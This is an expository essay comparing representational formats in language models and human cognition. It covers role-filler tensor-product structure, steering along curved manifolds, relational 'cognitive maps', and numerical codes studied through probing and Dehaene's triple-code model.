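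Two attention heads could build the tensor product for "cats chase dogs". Written out row by row, the table for that sentence is the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), and the table for "dogs chase cats" is (0, 1, 1, 0). For a fixed role, taking the outer product is multiplication by a matrix. The subject matrix turns (a, b) into (a, 0, b, 0), and the object matrix turns it into (0, a, 0, b). If one head at the last word attends to the subject and applies the first matrix, and another attends to the object and applies the second, the layer adds their outputs and obtains the tensor product. A later layer can recover the subject by keeping the first and third numbers. All of these operations are on Klein's list. Finding the subject and object is harder, because the heads can do it only if earlier layers have put suitable information about position and grammar into the vectors.

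No single position has to hold the whole tree. Every link in a tree joins two words, and the network can record it in the vector of whichever word comes later. In "cats chase dogs", the vector for "chase" can record that its subject is the first word, and the vector for "dogs" can record that "dogs" is the object of the second. When the rest of a sentence changes the analysis, as it does for "fish", a later vector has to record the correction.

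The scores attention computes to compare tokens are a further difficulty for Klein. Each head's scores form an array with a row and a column for every token in the text, and Klein counts arrays as supralinear. He can reply that his claim is about the residual stream and that the scores last only one layer. But if Mallory is right that these comparisons are vehicles too, a claim about the residual stream does not settle what formats the network has.

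Klein also decodes the residual stream of an early GPT model after each layer, using the sentence "when lions eat humans they get a bad". The most probable words at each position soon stop resembling the input, and he infers that the model does not guess the last word by preserving the sentence. But this method extracts one word from a vector of 768 numbers, so the vector could still hold a good deal of other information about the sentence.

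Klein's worry about size is stronger. If fillers have 1,000 numbers and there are 10 roles, a full tensor product takes 10,000 numbers, more than the several thousand in a typical model's vector. If a filler is itself a clause with its own roles, the total is 100,000. A network would have to compress such structures and accept errors, with more errors as sentences nest more deeply. Klein archived the paper as a draft that he was "not entirely happy with", but he still stands by its general argument. A transformer that handled short clauses well but lost track of deeply nested ones would fit both his view and a compressed role-filler format.

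## Evidence of different formats inside trained networks

A transformer could in principle build a tensor product, but trained networks may not. To find out, researchers compare a network's activation vectors with vectors whose organisation they know, then change the network's vectors and check whether its output changes as it would if they were organised the same way. Studies from 2026 have found role-filler structure, curves along which a variable changes, and stored links between people or things, sometimes more than one of these in the same model.

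### Replacing a network's vectors

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One type of network compresses the list into a single vector and produces its output from that vector alone, so the vector must hold both the letters and their order. They wrote an equation that builds a tensor product from the letters and their positions, and adjusted it until its vectors came as close as possible to the network's. They then replaced the network's vector with the equation's and counted how often the rest of the network still produced the whole reversed list.

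This equation cannot fit just any network. If E stands for the vector of a list and the roles are positions counted from the left, then

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z)

because the parts for "Q in first place" and "S in second place" cancel. A network that stored each list in some arbitrary way would violate such equalities.

The result depends on which roles the researchers choose. When a letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the equation gave correct output at least 99.98% of the time for each of ten networks. Positions counted only from the left worked poorly, as expected for a task that starts from the end of the list. Average accuracy with positions from both ends never fell below 97% across three tasks and four types of network, including transformers.

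More adjustable numbers did not guarantee a better fit. A rival scheme that defined a letter's role by its neighbours had 729 roles instead of 21 and did worse. The method can also detect a lack of structure. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, an equation that recorded only which letters were present fitted reasonably well.

Even a good fit does not show exactly which roles the network uses. An equation that uses positions from both ends would also fit a network that records positions only from the left, because the extra information does not worsen the fit.

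### From letters to language models

McCoy and colleagues then examined seven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. These models read from left to right, so the full stop is the first token at which a whole sentence is available. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct each sentence, word for word, from the vector of its full stop. The decoder was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and its accuracy was usually above 50% for sentences with varied grammar.

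For the varied sentences, the equation worked much better with roles based on word order than with grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The full stop therefore seems to carry something closer to a list of words than to a tree, which fits Klein's view that transformers have linear formats.

The decoder was also more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the model's own, scoring 96% against 71% for the middle layer of GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with some noise, and that the equation produces a clean version of it. That is plausible, but the equation receives the correct words and positions directly, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost. The comparison shows what kind of structure the decoder learned to read, but the 71% is the better measure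 of how well the model stores it.

This experiment cannot show that the language model itself uses the structure, because a newly trained decoder read the vectors. The researchers therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of computer code, and three ways of rewriting sentences. At every layer, they replaced the vectors of all tokens that varied between prompts with vectors computed from an equation, then let the model produce the answer. The most successful equation assumed that each token's vector holds that token and all earlier ones, each with a role suited to the task, such as "subject noun" or "second letter in list x". With this equation, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

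In these tasks, grammatical roles did better than word order, the reverse of the result for full stops. GPT-OSS may therefore organise sentences differently at different tokens. But only the second experiment asked the model to transform sentences, so the task may explain the difference.

### Moving "clever" from one noun to another

Editing one part of the structure is a stricter test than replacing all of it. Suppose the input is "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". The equation gives one vector for "clever" describing the subject and another for "clever" describing the object. If the researcher subtracts the first from the model's vectors and adds the second, the model should behave as if the input were "The doctor helped the clever lawyer".

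Across 31 kinds of edit like this, with 100 trials of each, GPT-OSS gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0% of trials, moving a whole relative clause in 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in "−2 + 3 × −4" to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked in 97.8% of trials. In the code task, moving a letter from one list to another worked in 95.0%.

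Perhaps the edits only changed a word's place in the sequence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with sentences such as these, where both edits move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognized the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognized the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognized the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognized the tutor behind the popular librarian".

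When the task was to change sentences like these from past to present tense, each edit always worked on its own type of sentence and never on the other. An edit of word order alone would have worked on both. The separation was weaker for some sentences with relative clauses, where the edit for the other type succeeded in up to 61% of trials, so the network probably relies partly on word order there.

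GPT-OSS also seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word, and to spread information about its role more widely. Changing which word fills a role worked almost as well when the researchers edited only that word's vectors, but changing the role itself worked much less well unless they also edited later tokens.

### Combinations missing from the fit

These results would also fit the scheme described earlier, in which a network has a separate direction for each pairing, such as doctor-as-subject, because the fitted equation could learn a vector for each pair. McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the equation without certain pairs, such as particular nouns in particular positions, and then tested it on them.

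If the network stored the pairs separately, the equation could at best identify the leftover words and guess where they go. With *n* unfamiliar pairs there are *n*! arrangements, so the guess would be right 1/*n*! of the time, or half the time for two pairs. The researchers checked this reasoning on a network they built with an unrelated random vector for every pair. The equation fitted the familiar pairs well and failed completely on the unfamiliar ones.

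For GPT-OSS, the results with two unfamiliar pairs were:

| Task | GPT-OSS's normal accuracy | Accuracy with two unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | above 96% | 43% |
| Syllogisms | 76% | 94% |
| Code | above 96% | 100% |
| Active to passive | 94% | 100% |
| Past to present tense | above 96% | 100% |
| Statement to question | above 96% | 100% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the test of unfamiliar pairs used a narrower range of inputs, which may explain why syllogisms look better there. The figures on the right may also be slightly too high, because they come from the data the researchers used to tune the method. On separate test data, every task except arithmetic still did clearly better than guessing. With five unfamiliar pairs, where guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time, the equation reached 86% for Gemma 3 27B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 86%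 for OLMo 2 13B when applied to the models' full stops.

This is the strongest evidence so far that language models have something like a sentential format, because the parts keep their identity when their roles change. Arithmetic is the exception, perhaps because digits have sizes that matter in a calculation and so are not just interchangeable symbols.

The test withheld pairs from the equation but not from the language models' training. Other work suggests that networks often do badly with new combinations. For example, Kim and Linzen (2020) found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop well-organised vectors only for the combinations it has encountered. If so, its format would look sentential, but the network would lack the open-ended ability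 to recombine ideas that made philosophers interested in such formats.

The study also does not show how a model builds these vectors or which of its later operations read them. The researchers supplied the roles. The sentences were short and had limited nesting, so the results are little evidence of whether compressed structures break down in deeply nested sentences.

### Days of the week on a curve

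A network could represent the days of the week as seven unrelated symbols or as points on a circle, like the months described earlier. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked for such layouts in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activation vectors for questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, in order. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, which form their own loop because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours.

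Next, they changed the model's vector step by step from the average for one day to the average for another, such as from Tuesday to Friday. One path followed the fitted curve and the other was a straight line, the usual method for steering a model. Along the curve, the model's answer moved smoothly through the days in between. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. The researchers repeated this with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages:

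| Variable | Correlation, distances along the curve | Correlation, straight-line distances | Unnaturalness of outputs, curve | Unnaturalness of outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations compare distances between activation vectors with distances along the curve of outputs. The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from those the model normally produces, summed over the whole path. Steering along the curve reduced this total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

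Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the curved layout shapes the model's behaviour. The smooth steering is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they fitted the curve through the days in weekday order. Suppose the vectors for the seven days were all 1 apart, as unrelated symbols might be. Monday would still be 1 from Sunday and 3 from Thursday along a path that joined the days in weekday order, and moving along that path would still take the model from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. The high correlations in the second column could therefore arise even without a circle.

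The straight-line distances are more informative because they do not depend on the order in which the vectors are joined. If the seven days were all equally far apart, these distances could not correlate with the order of the outputs. The correlation of 0.89 is therefore good evidence that Llama puts neighbouring days close together. Ages may still be ordered despite their lower correlation, since a long curve can bend so much that only near neighbours are close in a straight line.

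Wurgaft and colleagues also tested the link in reverse. They started with a smooth path of outputs and searched for activation vectors that would produce it. The vectors they found were closer to the fitted curve than a straight line was, scoring 0.77 against the line's 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages, where 1 is a perfect match. This is better evidence because the search did not require the vectors to follow the curve, although the match for ages was only moderate.

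All of this took place at layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. So close to the end, the vector may lie on a circle because the model is preparing a probability for each day, and the model could have done the calculation earlier in another format. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the output directly and did not manipulate intermediate steps. Their results support an analog or map-like layout for the answer, but not necessarily for the calculation that produced it.

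### Layouts that a model learns from its prompt

The circle of weekdays presumably reflects patterns in the training data. Another experiment, based on a task by Park and colleagues (2025), used layouts that the model could learn only from its prompt. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a five-by-five grid, walked randomly between neighbouring points, and showed the model the resulting sequence of words. With a long enough sequence, the model predicts the neighbours of the current word, and its activation vectors form a surface that resembles the grid.

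Straight-line distances between the vectors correlated at 0.90 with distances on the corresponding surface of outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues could also move the model's position up or down the grid while barely changing its left-right position, or the reverse. This fits a map-like format, in which each marker's position reflects its relations to the others and the two directions can vary separately.

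The researchers also trained a small network on videos of a car in a valley to predict the next frame. When they steered its vectors along a fitted curve, the car in the decoded pictures moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered in a straight line, the car blurred halfway and then jumped to its destination. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances on the two curves, but the two sets of distances were not independent, because the researchers calculated the network's "output" probabilities over positions from its activation vectors. The decoded pictures are therefore the better evidence.

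### Family relations as links

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, asked whether language models build something like the "cognitive maps" that researchers attribute to animals. They gave 11 models two statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about relations that the statements imply. The 14 settings also covered order, such as who is older, interactions of the kind found in biological networks, and equivalence.

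Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when the names were random three-letter strings, so they could not have relied on learned facts about those names. But their success does not show which format they used, because a model could get the same answers by combining stored statements, following links from person to person, or placing everyone on an inner map. Anderson's argument about compensating processes applies to networks as well as to people. Similarly, passing a test once thought to require mental pictures does not show which format a language model uses.

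Qin and colleagues therefore combined activation vectors from different prompts. In one prompt, Alice is Beth's mother and Carol is Beth's daughter. In another, Eve is Daisy's daughter. The researchers replaced the vectors for the first mention of Beth with those for Eve. If the model had attached the fact "has mother Daisy" to Eve's name, it should then have called Daisy Eve's mother. Instead, it named Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the family. The researchers infer that the model has something like an abstract symbol for the middle person, to which it attaches a name.

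Names and places were also largely separable. The researchers measured how a name's vector changes when the person moves from one place in the family to another, and applied the same change to other names. In most settings, the model then behaved as if those people had swapped places.

The next experiment tested whether the model stored links or coordinates. A coordinate here would be a number for each person's generation, with Alice at 0 and each daughter one lower than her mother. In the original text, Beth is at −1 and Carol at −2. A second text says "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", which puts Beth at +1 and Carol at 0, the same generation as Alice. The researchers took the vectors for the second statement from this text and inserted them into the original. If Carol's vector contained a coordinate, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister. If it contained only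 the link from Beth, she should remain Alice's granddaughter.

The models mostly treated her as Alice's granddaughter. They seem to store the link for each statement and follow the links to answer questions, much like the baboons' list with pointers. In some cases, mostly family trees, the answers shifted towards those the coordinates predict and sometimes nearly matched them. The vectors for some relation words also depended on what had come before. So the models may use both methods, and Qin and colleagues do not know why some questions lead them to use one more than the other.

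In their last experiment, the researchers edited what attention retrieves. They found a small set of keys and values that lead from a name to the symbol for a person, and another set that leads from the symbol back to a name. When they changed only the values that lead back to Alice's name, the model gave contradictory answers, saying that Beth's mother was Daisy but still identifying Beth as Alice's daughter.

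Camp argued that a single map cannot be inconsistent. A model with a labelled map would presumably use the same label for both questions, so relabelling one marker should change both answers. Here the model stored the name separately for each direction, as when an office keeps one index of names by room and another of rooms by name. Despite the title, the stored structure resembles a set of linked records more than a map, although a person could draw a family tree from those records.

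Differences between the prompts may explain why a model formed a map-like surface for the grid but not for the families. The grid prompt was a long sequence that visited the same points repeatedly, and the model only had to predict the next word. The families had three members and two stated relations. Tracing two links takes little computation, so working out coordinates in advance would save little. A model might do so for a family of 30, or if it had to answer many questions, just as translation between formats is worthwhile only when enough work follows. Researchers could test this by lengthening the chain of relations and repeating the experiment with the generations.

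### Several formats or several descriptions?

Two of these studies examine Llama 3.1 8B. Its representations at full stops fit a role-filler equation that also holds for unfamiliar pairs, and its representations of weekdays lie roughly in a circle. Similarly, GPT-OSS seems to use word order in one place and grammar in another. These networks appear to contain several formats, but the researchers may have described one format in several ways.

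Role-filler structure, for example, is compatible with a circular representation of the days of the week. A model could encode "The meeting moved from Tuesday to Friday" by combining Tuesday's point on the circle with a vector for the role of starting day, combining Friday's point with a vector for the role of new day, and adding the two results. Researchers looking for either structure would find it.

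A single label can also hide differences. A tensor product and a simple sum both count as role-filler codes here, but in a tensor product, the effect of moving a word from subject to object depends on the word. With the vectors used earlier for cats, dogs, subject and object, moving "cats" changes its vector by (−1, 1, 0, 0), while moving "dogs" changes its vector by (0, 0, −1, 1). In a sum, the change would be the same for both words, which is what Qin and colleagues found for names. A sum is enough there because each token's vector holds one name and one role. A vector that summarised a whole sentence would need more than a sum, as the cats and dogs example showed.

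The equation that McCoy and colleagues fitted cannot distinguish these cases for a vector with one name and one role. If every filler vector and every role vector ends in a constant 1, their tensor product contains both original vectors among its entries, and the equation's final step can add them. The researchers accept that a good fit identifies only a family of codes.

An experiment on the weekdays could be a better test. A model would read that a meeting moved from Tuesday to Friday, then answer how many days later it is (three) and which day it was on before (Tuesday). The researcher would look for a part of the model's vectors, or subspace, in which the days form a circle, and change only that part from Tuesday to Wednesday. If the model has a single representation of each day, both answers should change, to "two" and "Wednesday". If it uses the circle to count and another subspace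 to recall the name, only the first answer should change. Changing the other subspace should then change only the second.

On a perfect circle, the point halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday lies close to the centre, but still in the direction of Wednesday and Thursday. A model that used only the direction would output one of those days with low confidence. The jumps that Wurgaft and colleagues saw suggest that the days may also differ in other dimensions, where they do not lie in a circle.

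Even a clean separation would not be enough to show two formats, because the answers about Beth's mother and Alice's daughter were also separable, and there the model probably had two stores in one format. The researcher would also have to show that later layers use different kinds of variation in each subspace. In the circle, one rotation should turn any day into the next, so a rotation fitted on Monday to Friday should also turn Saturday into Sunday. In the other subspace, if the days are separate symbols, a change fitted on some days should not help predict the changes for the rest. The model's answers after each change would show which regularities it relies on. If the same rotation worked in both subspaces and changed both answers in the same way, the simpler explanation would be that the model has one format and stores the day twice.

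## Numbers in several formats, in people and in language models

To show that a network stores weekdays in two formats, a researcher has to know what each format would look like. Psychologists have already worked out much of this for numbers. The digit 7, the word "seven" and a group of seven dots all stand for the same number. Mistakes in translating between these formats are also easy to measure, because every number has a definite size and spelling.

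### Three codes in the brain

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene introduced the triple-code model in 1992. Dehaene (2002), in *Verbal and Nonverbal Representations of Numbers in the Human Brain*, describes its three codes:

| Code | How it represents a number | Typical tasks | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | a string of digits | multi-digit calculation, telling odd from even | visual areas at the lower rear of both hemispheres |
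| Quantity | a point on a number line | comparing, approximating, subtracting | inferior parietal areas of both hemispheres |
| Verbal | a sequence of words | recalling memorised facts, such as "nine times nine, eighty-one" | language areas of the left hemisphere |

In the left hemisphere, the model has a route in each direction between every pair of its three codes, six in all. The right hemisphere has no verbal code, so it needs only two. A direct route between digits and words allows someone to read "47" aloud without working out how large it is, so not every translation has to pass through the quantity code. *Numbers and Language* (2018), a review chapter, lists such a route among researchers' findings.

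The quantity code seems to be analog. People choose the larger of 9 and 5 faster than the larger of 9 and 8, much as they find it easier to compare lines of very different lengths. When they judge whether two-digit numbers are above or below 65, they are slower for 59 than for 51, although the first digit settles the answer in both cases. Their response times also change smoothly, with no jump where the tens digit changes. People comparing the digits separately could produce this pattern only if they gave the units digit about a tenth of the weight of the tens digit, which amounts to working out the quantity.

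Dehaene (2007) models the code as a population of neurons, each with a preferred number *p*. A neuron's response to *n* objects is proportional to

exp(−(ln n − ln p)² / 2w²)

where *w* is the width of its tuning. A neuron that prefers 10 responds equally to 5 and 20, because both differ from 10 by a factor of two. On this model, the ratio between two numbers determines how easily people can tell them apart, so distinguishing 5 dots from 10 is as easy as distinguishing 500 from 1,000. Dehaene also suggests, more speculatively, that learning number symbols makes the number line more precise.

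Cases of brain damage show how separate the codes are. Two patients could no longer read words after damage to visual areas of the left hemisphere. When researchers showed them 44 pairs of two-digit numbers, one misread 89% of the pairs aloud and the other 91%, yet both always pointed to the larger number. One patient read 78 and 76 as "seventy-eight, seventy-nine" but pointed to 78.

Their mistakes in arithmetic depended on whether the operation relied on words or quantities. They might misread 2 × 3 as "two times five" and answer "ten", because people retrieve multiplication facts through words. But they might misread 3 − 1 as "nine minus one" and still correctly answer "two". On Dehaene's account, the right hemisphere still recognised the digits and passed on their quantities, which are enough for subtraction.

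Other patients show that either kind of knowledge can survive without the other. One, with damage deep in the left hemisphere, lost memorised facts such as 3 × 3, along with the alphabet, nursery rhymes and prayers, but could still compare numbers and do simple additions and subtractions. Another had Gerstmann's syndrome, which typically follows damage to the left inferior parietal area. He remembered multiplication facts but failed 75% of simple subtractions, and he said that 3 was halfway between 4 and 8. But he was quite good at finding the middle of two letters or two months, so his problem was with numbers and not with ordered sequences in general. These cases are evidence that the systems are separate, but the evidence that they have different formats comes more from the response times.

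Dehaene holds that the quantity code is the same for every notation. In one of his experiments, electrical activity over the parietal areas varied with the distance between two numbers, but not with whether people saw digits or words. Critics argue that one group of neurons may code the quantity of "7" and another the quantity of "seven". Scalp electrodes pool the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they could easily miss this difference.

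### From a quantity to a word

People are poor at translating a large quantity into a number word. In a summary of his lectures, Dehaene reports that untrained adults can estimate even very large sets of dots quickly, but that their estimates are often too low. He cites work by Véronique Izard and himself from 2008, which found that a power law relates the estimate *R* to the true number *n*:

R = k·n^β

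With k = 1.2 and β = 0.85, for example, a person would call 30 dots "22" and 100 dots "60".

Izard and Dehaene also recalibrated people by telling them that a set contained 30 dots, when it sometimes contained 25 or 39. A few such trials shifted estimates across the whole range. In the example, someone who learned that 30 dots are "30" and adjusted only *k* would raise her estimate for 100 dots from 60 to 83, without seeing a labelled set of 100. One would expect this if the translation followed a rule. If people instead relied on a list of separate pairings between quantities and words, a label for 30 should have changed little except the estimates near 30.

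Vul, Barner and Sullivan (2013), in *Slow drift of individuals' magnitude-to-number mapping*, asked whether the translation also changes without any feedback. Twenty-four students each saw 300 arrays of dots, for a quarter of a second each, and typed how many they thought there were. They were accurate up to about 10, and beyond that most guessed too low. For 20 of the 24, a line with a bend described the answers better than a straight one. If *c* is the number at which the bend occurs and *s* is the slope after it, the estimate for a larger number is

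R = c·(n/c)^s

If the bend is at 10 and the slope is 0.8, a student calls 100 dots "63". If the slope falls to 0.7, she calls them "50", while her estimate for 12 dots hardly changes. So if the slope varies during the session, estimates will vary more for large numbers than for small ones, as the students' estimates did.

Vul and colleagues estimated each student's slope twice to find out whether it changed during the session. The slopes from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials correlated at 0.97, but those from the first and second halves of the session correlated at only 0.83. The biases were stable enough to tell the students apart, but they drifted over something like 100 trials, or ten minutes. Vul and colleagues conclude that translating quantities into words adds error to the noise in the quantity code. But a slow change in how the students perceived the dots would produce the same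 correlations. Having the students also judge which of two arrays was larger, at intervals through the session, would separate the explanations, because that task needs no number words.

It is also unclear how much of the compression of large numbers comes from the quantity code. Medical Xpress (2014) described an experiment in which adults moved a finger to a number's place on a line. For 20, they first drifted right, towards where 20 would be if equal ratios took up equal lengths, and then corrected their course. On a line from 1 to 40, that place is about four-fifths of the way along, while the correct place is near the middle. Dotan, one of the researchers, said two systems seemed to compete.

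Dotan and Dehaene (2016), in *On the origins of logarithmic number to position mapping*, later modelled the task as a series of stages. Both exact and approximate representations of a number affect how long the first stage takes. Faster responses to small numbers could explain some logarithmic patterns, but not others that the paper reports in children and in a person with a brain injury. Cicchini, Anobile and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty and Prior Assumptions, Rather Than Innate Logarithmic Encoding, Explain Nonlinear Number-to-Space Mapping*, instead attribute the compression to how people respond when they are unsure, based on a study in which 78 adults placed arrays of dots on a line. Someone who sees a large quantity imprecisely may reasonably shift her answer towards the numbers she expects. If so, the curve arises when people translate the quantity into a position, and the inner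 scale need not be logarithmic.

### Size and spelling in language models

Language models usually receive numbers as text, so they have to learn from text both that 331 is close to 357 and that 331 differs from 231 by one digit. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two distances.

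The spelling distance is the smallest number of digits one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. The numerical distance follows the logarithmic pattern seen in people. Apart from a small correction for zero, their formula reduces to

d(x, y) = 1 − (smaller number / larger number)

By this measure, 331 is closer to 357 (a distance of 0.07) than to 231 (0.30), but its spelling is closer to 231, which differs by one digit, than to 357, which differs by two.

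The researchers also ran the test with a label from programming around each number: int(), for a whole number, or str(), for a string of characters. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the six models:

| Prompt | Numerical distance alone | Spelling distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 61% | 21% | 73% |
| Labelled as integers | 65% | 16% | 72% |
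| Labelled as strings | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The first two figures in each row add up to more than the third because the two distances overlap. For example, 123 and 124 are close by both measures. The labels shifted the ratings in the expected directions, but neither removed the influence of the other distance.

The averages combine models that differed greatly. Without a label, numerical distance explained about 78% of the variation for the larger Llama and spelling only 11%, while for GPT-4o the figures were 43% and 36%. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, which uses only the digits 0 to 3, spelling became the better predictor for both models. Models may rely more on a number's spelling when they have had less practice with its value.

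Rating similarity is an ambiguous task, since a person might reasonably call 331 and 231 similar because they look alike. Marjieh and colleagues therefore added a task with only one right answer. For example, the model had to choose which of two test tubes, at 231 and 357 parts per million, was closer to a required concentration of 331. The smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, chose the tube with the more similar digits 37% of the time, the larger one 11% of the time, and GPT-4o 0.02% of the time. With five-digit numbers, the rates rose to 47%, 19% and 0.4%.

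GPT-4o's similarity ratings had depended heavily on spelling, yet it almost never made the mistake, so it could evidently use size without interference from spelling when the question called for it. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to which information a model would use in a decision. GPT-4o's ratings may show only that it interpreted "similar" to include spelling.

The researchers trained two probes on the smaller Llama's internal vectors, one to predict numerical distance and the other to predict spelling distance. The numerical probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with spelling distance. The spelling probe's predictions correlated at 0.65 with spelling distance and 0.53 with numerical distance. Marjieh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of information are partly entangled. Even perfect probes would show some cross-correlation, because the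 two distances are themselves correlated, but the spelling probe's 0.53 correlation with numerical distance suggests a good deal of mixing.

This result is surprising because every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token for these models. The model does not receive "331" as three digits, so it must have learned which digits the token contains, much as the Arabic code in people contains a string of digits. Size and spelling arrange the same thousand tokens differently, so they are good candidates for two formats. But Marjieh and colleagues left it to future work to test whether changing the vectors would make a model switch from one arrangement to the other.

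### Correct in the vectors, wrong in the answer

Language models can have trouble comparing numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger. The models always answered correctly when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notations differed and the prompt included one worked example, their accuracy was between 50% and 70%; guessing would give 50%.

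Yet a probe applied to the vector at the end of the question identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 55% of the questions correctly, but the probe on its vectors scored 95%.

A linear probe can compare two numbers by itself, so its success doesn't show that the models had made the comparison and then failed to report it. If the vector contains the logarithms of both numbers along two directions, the probe only has to subtract one from the other and check the sign. Yuchi and colleagues have some evidence against this simpler explanation. They trained other probes to predict the size of each number, or the ratio of the two. Comparing the predicted sizes was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. In four of the seven models, the probe for the larger number did much better on close pairs than the size or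 ratio probes, which suggests that those models had already computed something about the order.

Some of the gap may have little to do with numbers. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored near 50% because they almost always named the second number, whatever the values. Adding examples to the prompt improved performance, so part of the failure was in how the models handled the task.

In Mistral 7B, a single probe trained on the vectors for both ordinary and scientific notation recovered the logarithm of a number's size almost perfectly. Its typical error in the number itself was 2.3%, rising to 19% on real scientific papers. But a probe trained only on ordinary notation explained just 56% of the variation when tested on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation explained 34% when tested on ordinary notation. So the model does not seem to put both notations on one number line.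 A probe trained on both can find a direction that happens to work for each, so its success does not show that the model has the notation-independent quantity code that Dehaene attributes to people.

Yuchi and colleagues then trained the models on the comparison task. Ordinary training raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6%. In a second version they added a term for the probe's error:

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss

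This method rewarded a model both for answering correctly and for making the comparison easier to read from its vectors. Average accuracy rose another 3.2 points, to 94.8%. Mistral 7B improved from 95.7% to 99.3%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

The result suggests that better inner representations lead to better answers, but the training changed both at once. Yuchi and colleagues state that probing reveals what a model represents, not what it uses, and they did not alter the vectors while a model was answering. When the patients who misread numbers pointed to the larger one, their pointing showed that the quantity guided an action, whereas in the models only a classifier built by the researchers is known to use the correct comparison.

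Larger models answer more accurately. GPT-4.1 was correct on 94% of the mixed pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on 92%, and both had the most trouble when the numbers were close. Both answer without first working through the problem in text. A reasoning model could write 5.7 × 10² as 570 and then compare two ordinary numbers, which even the small models did perfectly. This would probably remove most of the errors, but the model would be converting the notation in its written text, so its success would be little evidence that its vectors put both notations on a common scale. Yuchi and colleagues could not check how the GPT-4.1 models represent numbers, because outsiders cannot probe closed models.

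### Digits, words and two paths to a sum

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9, as digits and as words, into sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other topics. They recorded the vectors in four models: BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics. The digits and the words occupied separate regions, but the numbers lay in a similar order within each region, so the two sets ran roughly parallel.

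Much of this evidence about notation comes from two-dimensional pictures of the vectors, which can distort distances. If it holds up, the arrangement differs from the triple-code model, in which people's verbal code is a sequence of words suited to recalling facts, with no number line of its own. Digits and number words laid out the same way in two places look more like one format stored twice, which is closer to the view of Dehaene's critics that each notation has its own quantity code.

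Hu and colleagues rotated and rescaled the number layouts from different tasks to fit one another and found an average mismatch of about 0.01, against at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. In the mathematical model, the main directions for one task usually captured less than a fifth of the variation in another, yet linear mappings could largely turn one task's layout into another's, with correlations mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Such mappings would make translation simple, since a single matrix could move all nine numbers from one task's region to another's. But with only nine numbers, flexible mappings find good fits easily, and Hu and colleagues report no shuffled comparison for these correlations. They also did not test whether any layer applies such a mapping.

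In the same model, the direction that distinguishes odd from even numbers was almost at a right angle to the direction for size (88.8 degrees), so a layer could read either property without disturbing the other. The direction for prime numbers was 68.8 degrees from the direction for size, perhaps because primes become rarer as numbers grow.

A model can also combine a rough quantity with exact digits. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers and finds that it uses parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path arrives at a rough total, such as 92. Another works like a lookup table. It has a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95 as long as the rough total is less than 5 away from it, because 95 is then the nearest number that ends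 in 5. Neither path needs to carry a one. Small transformers trained only on addition can learn to carry, so the architecture does not force a network to add in this way.

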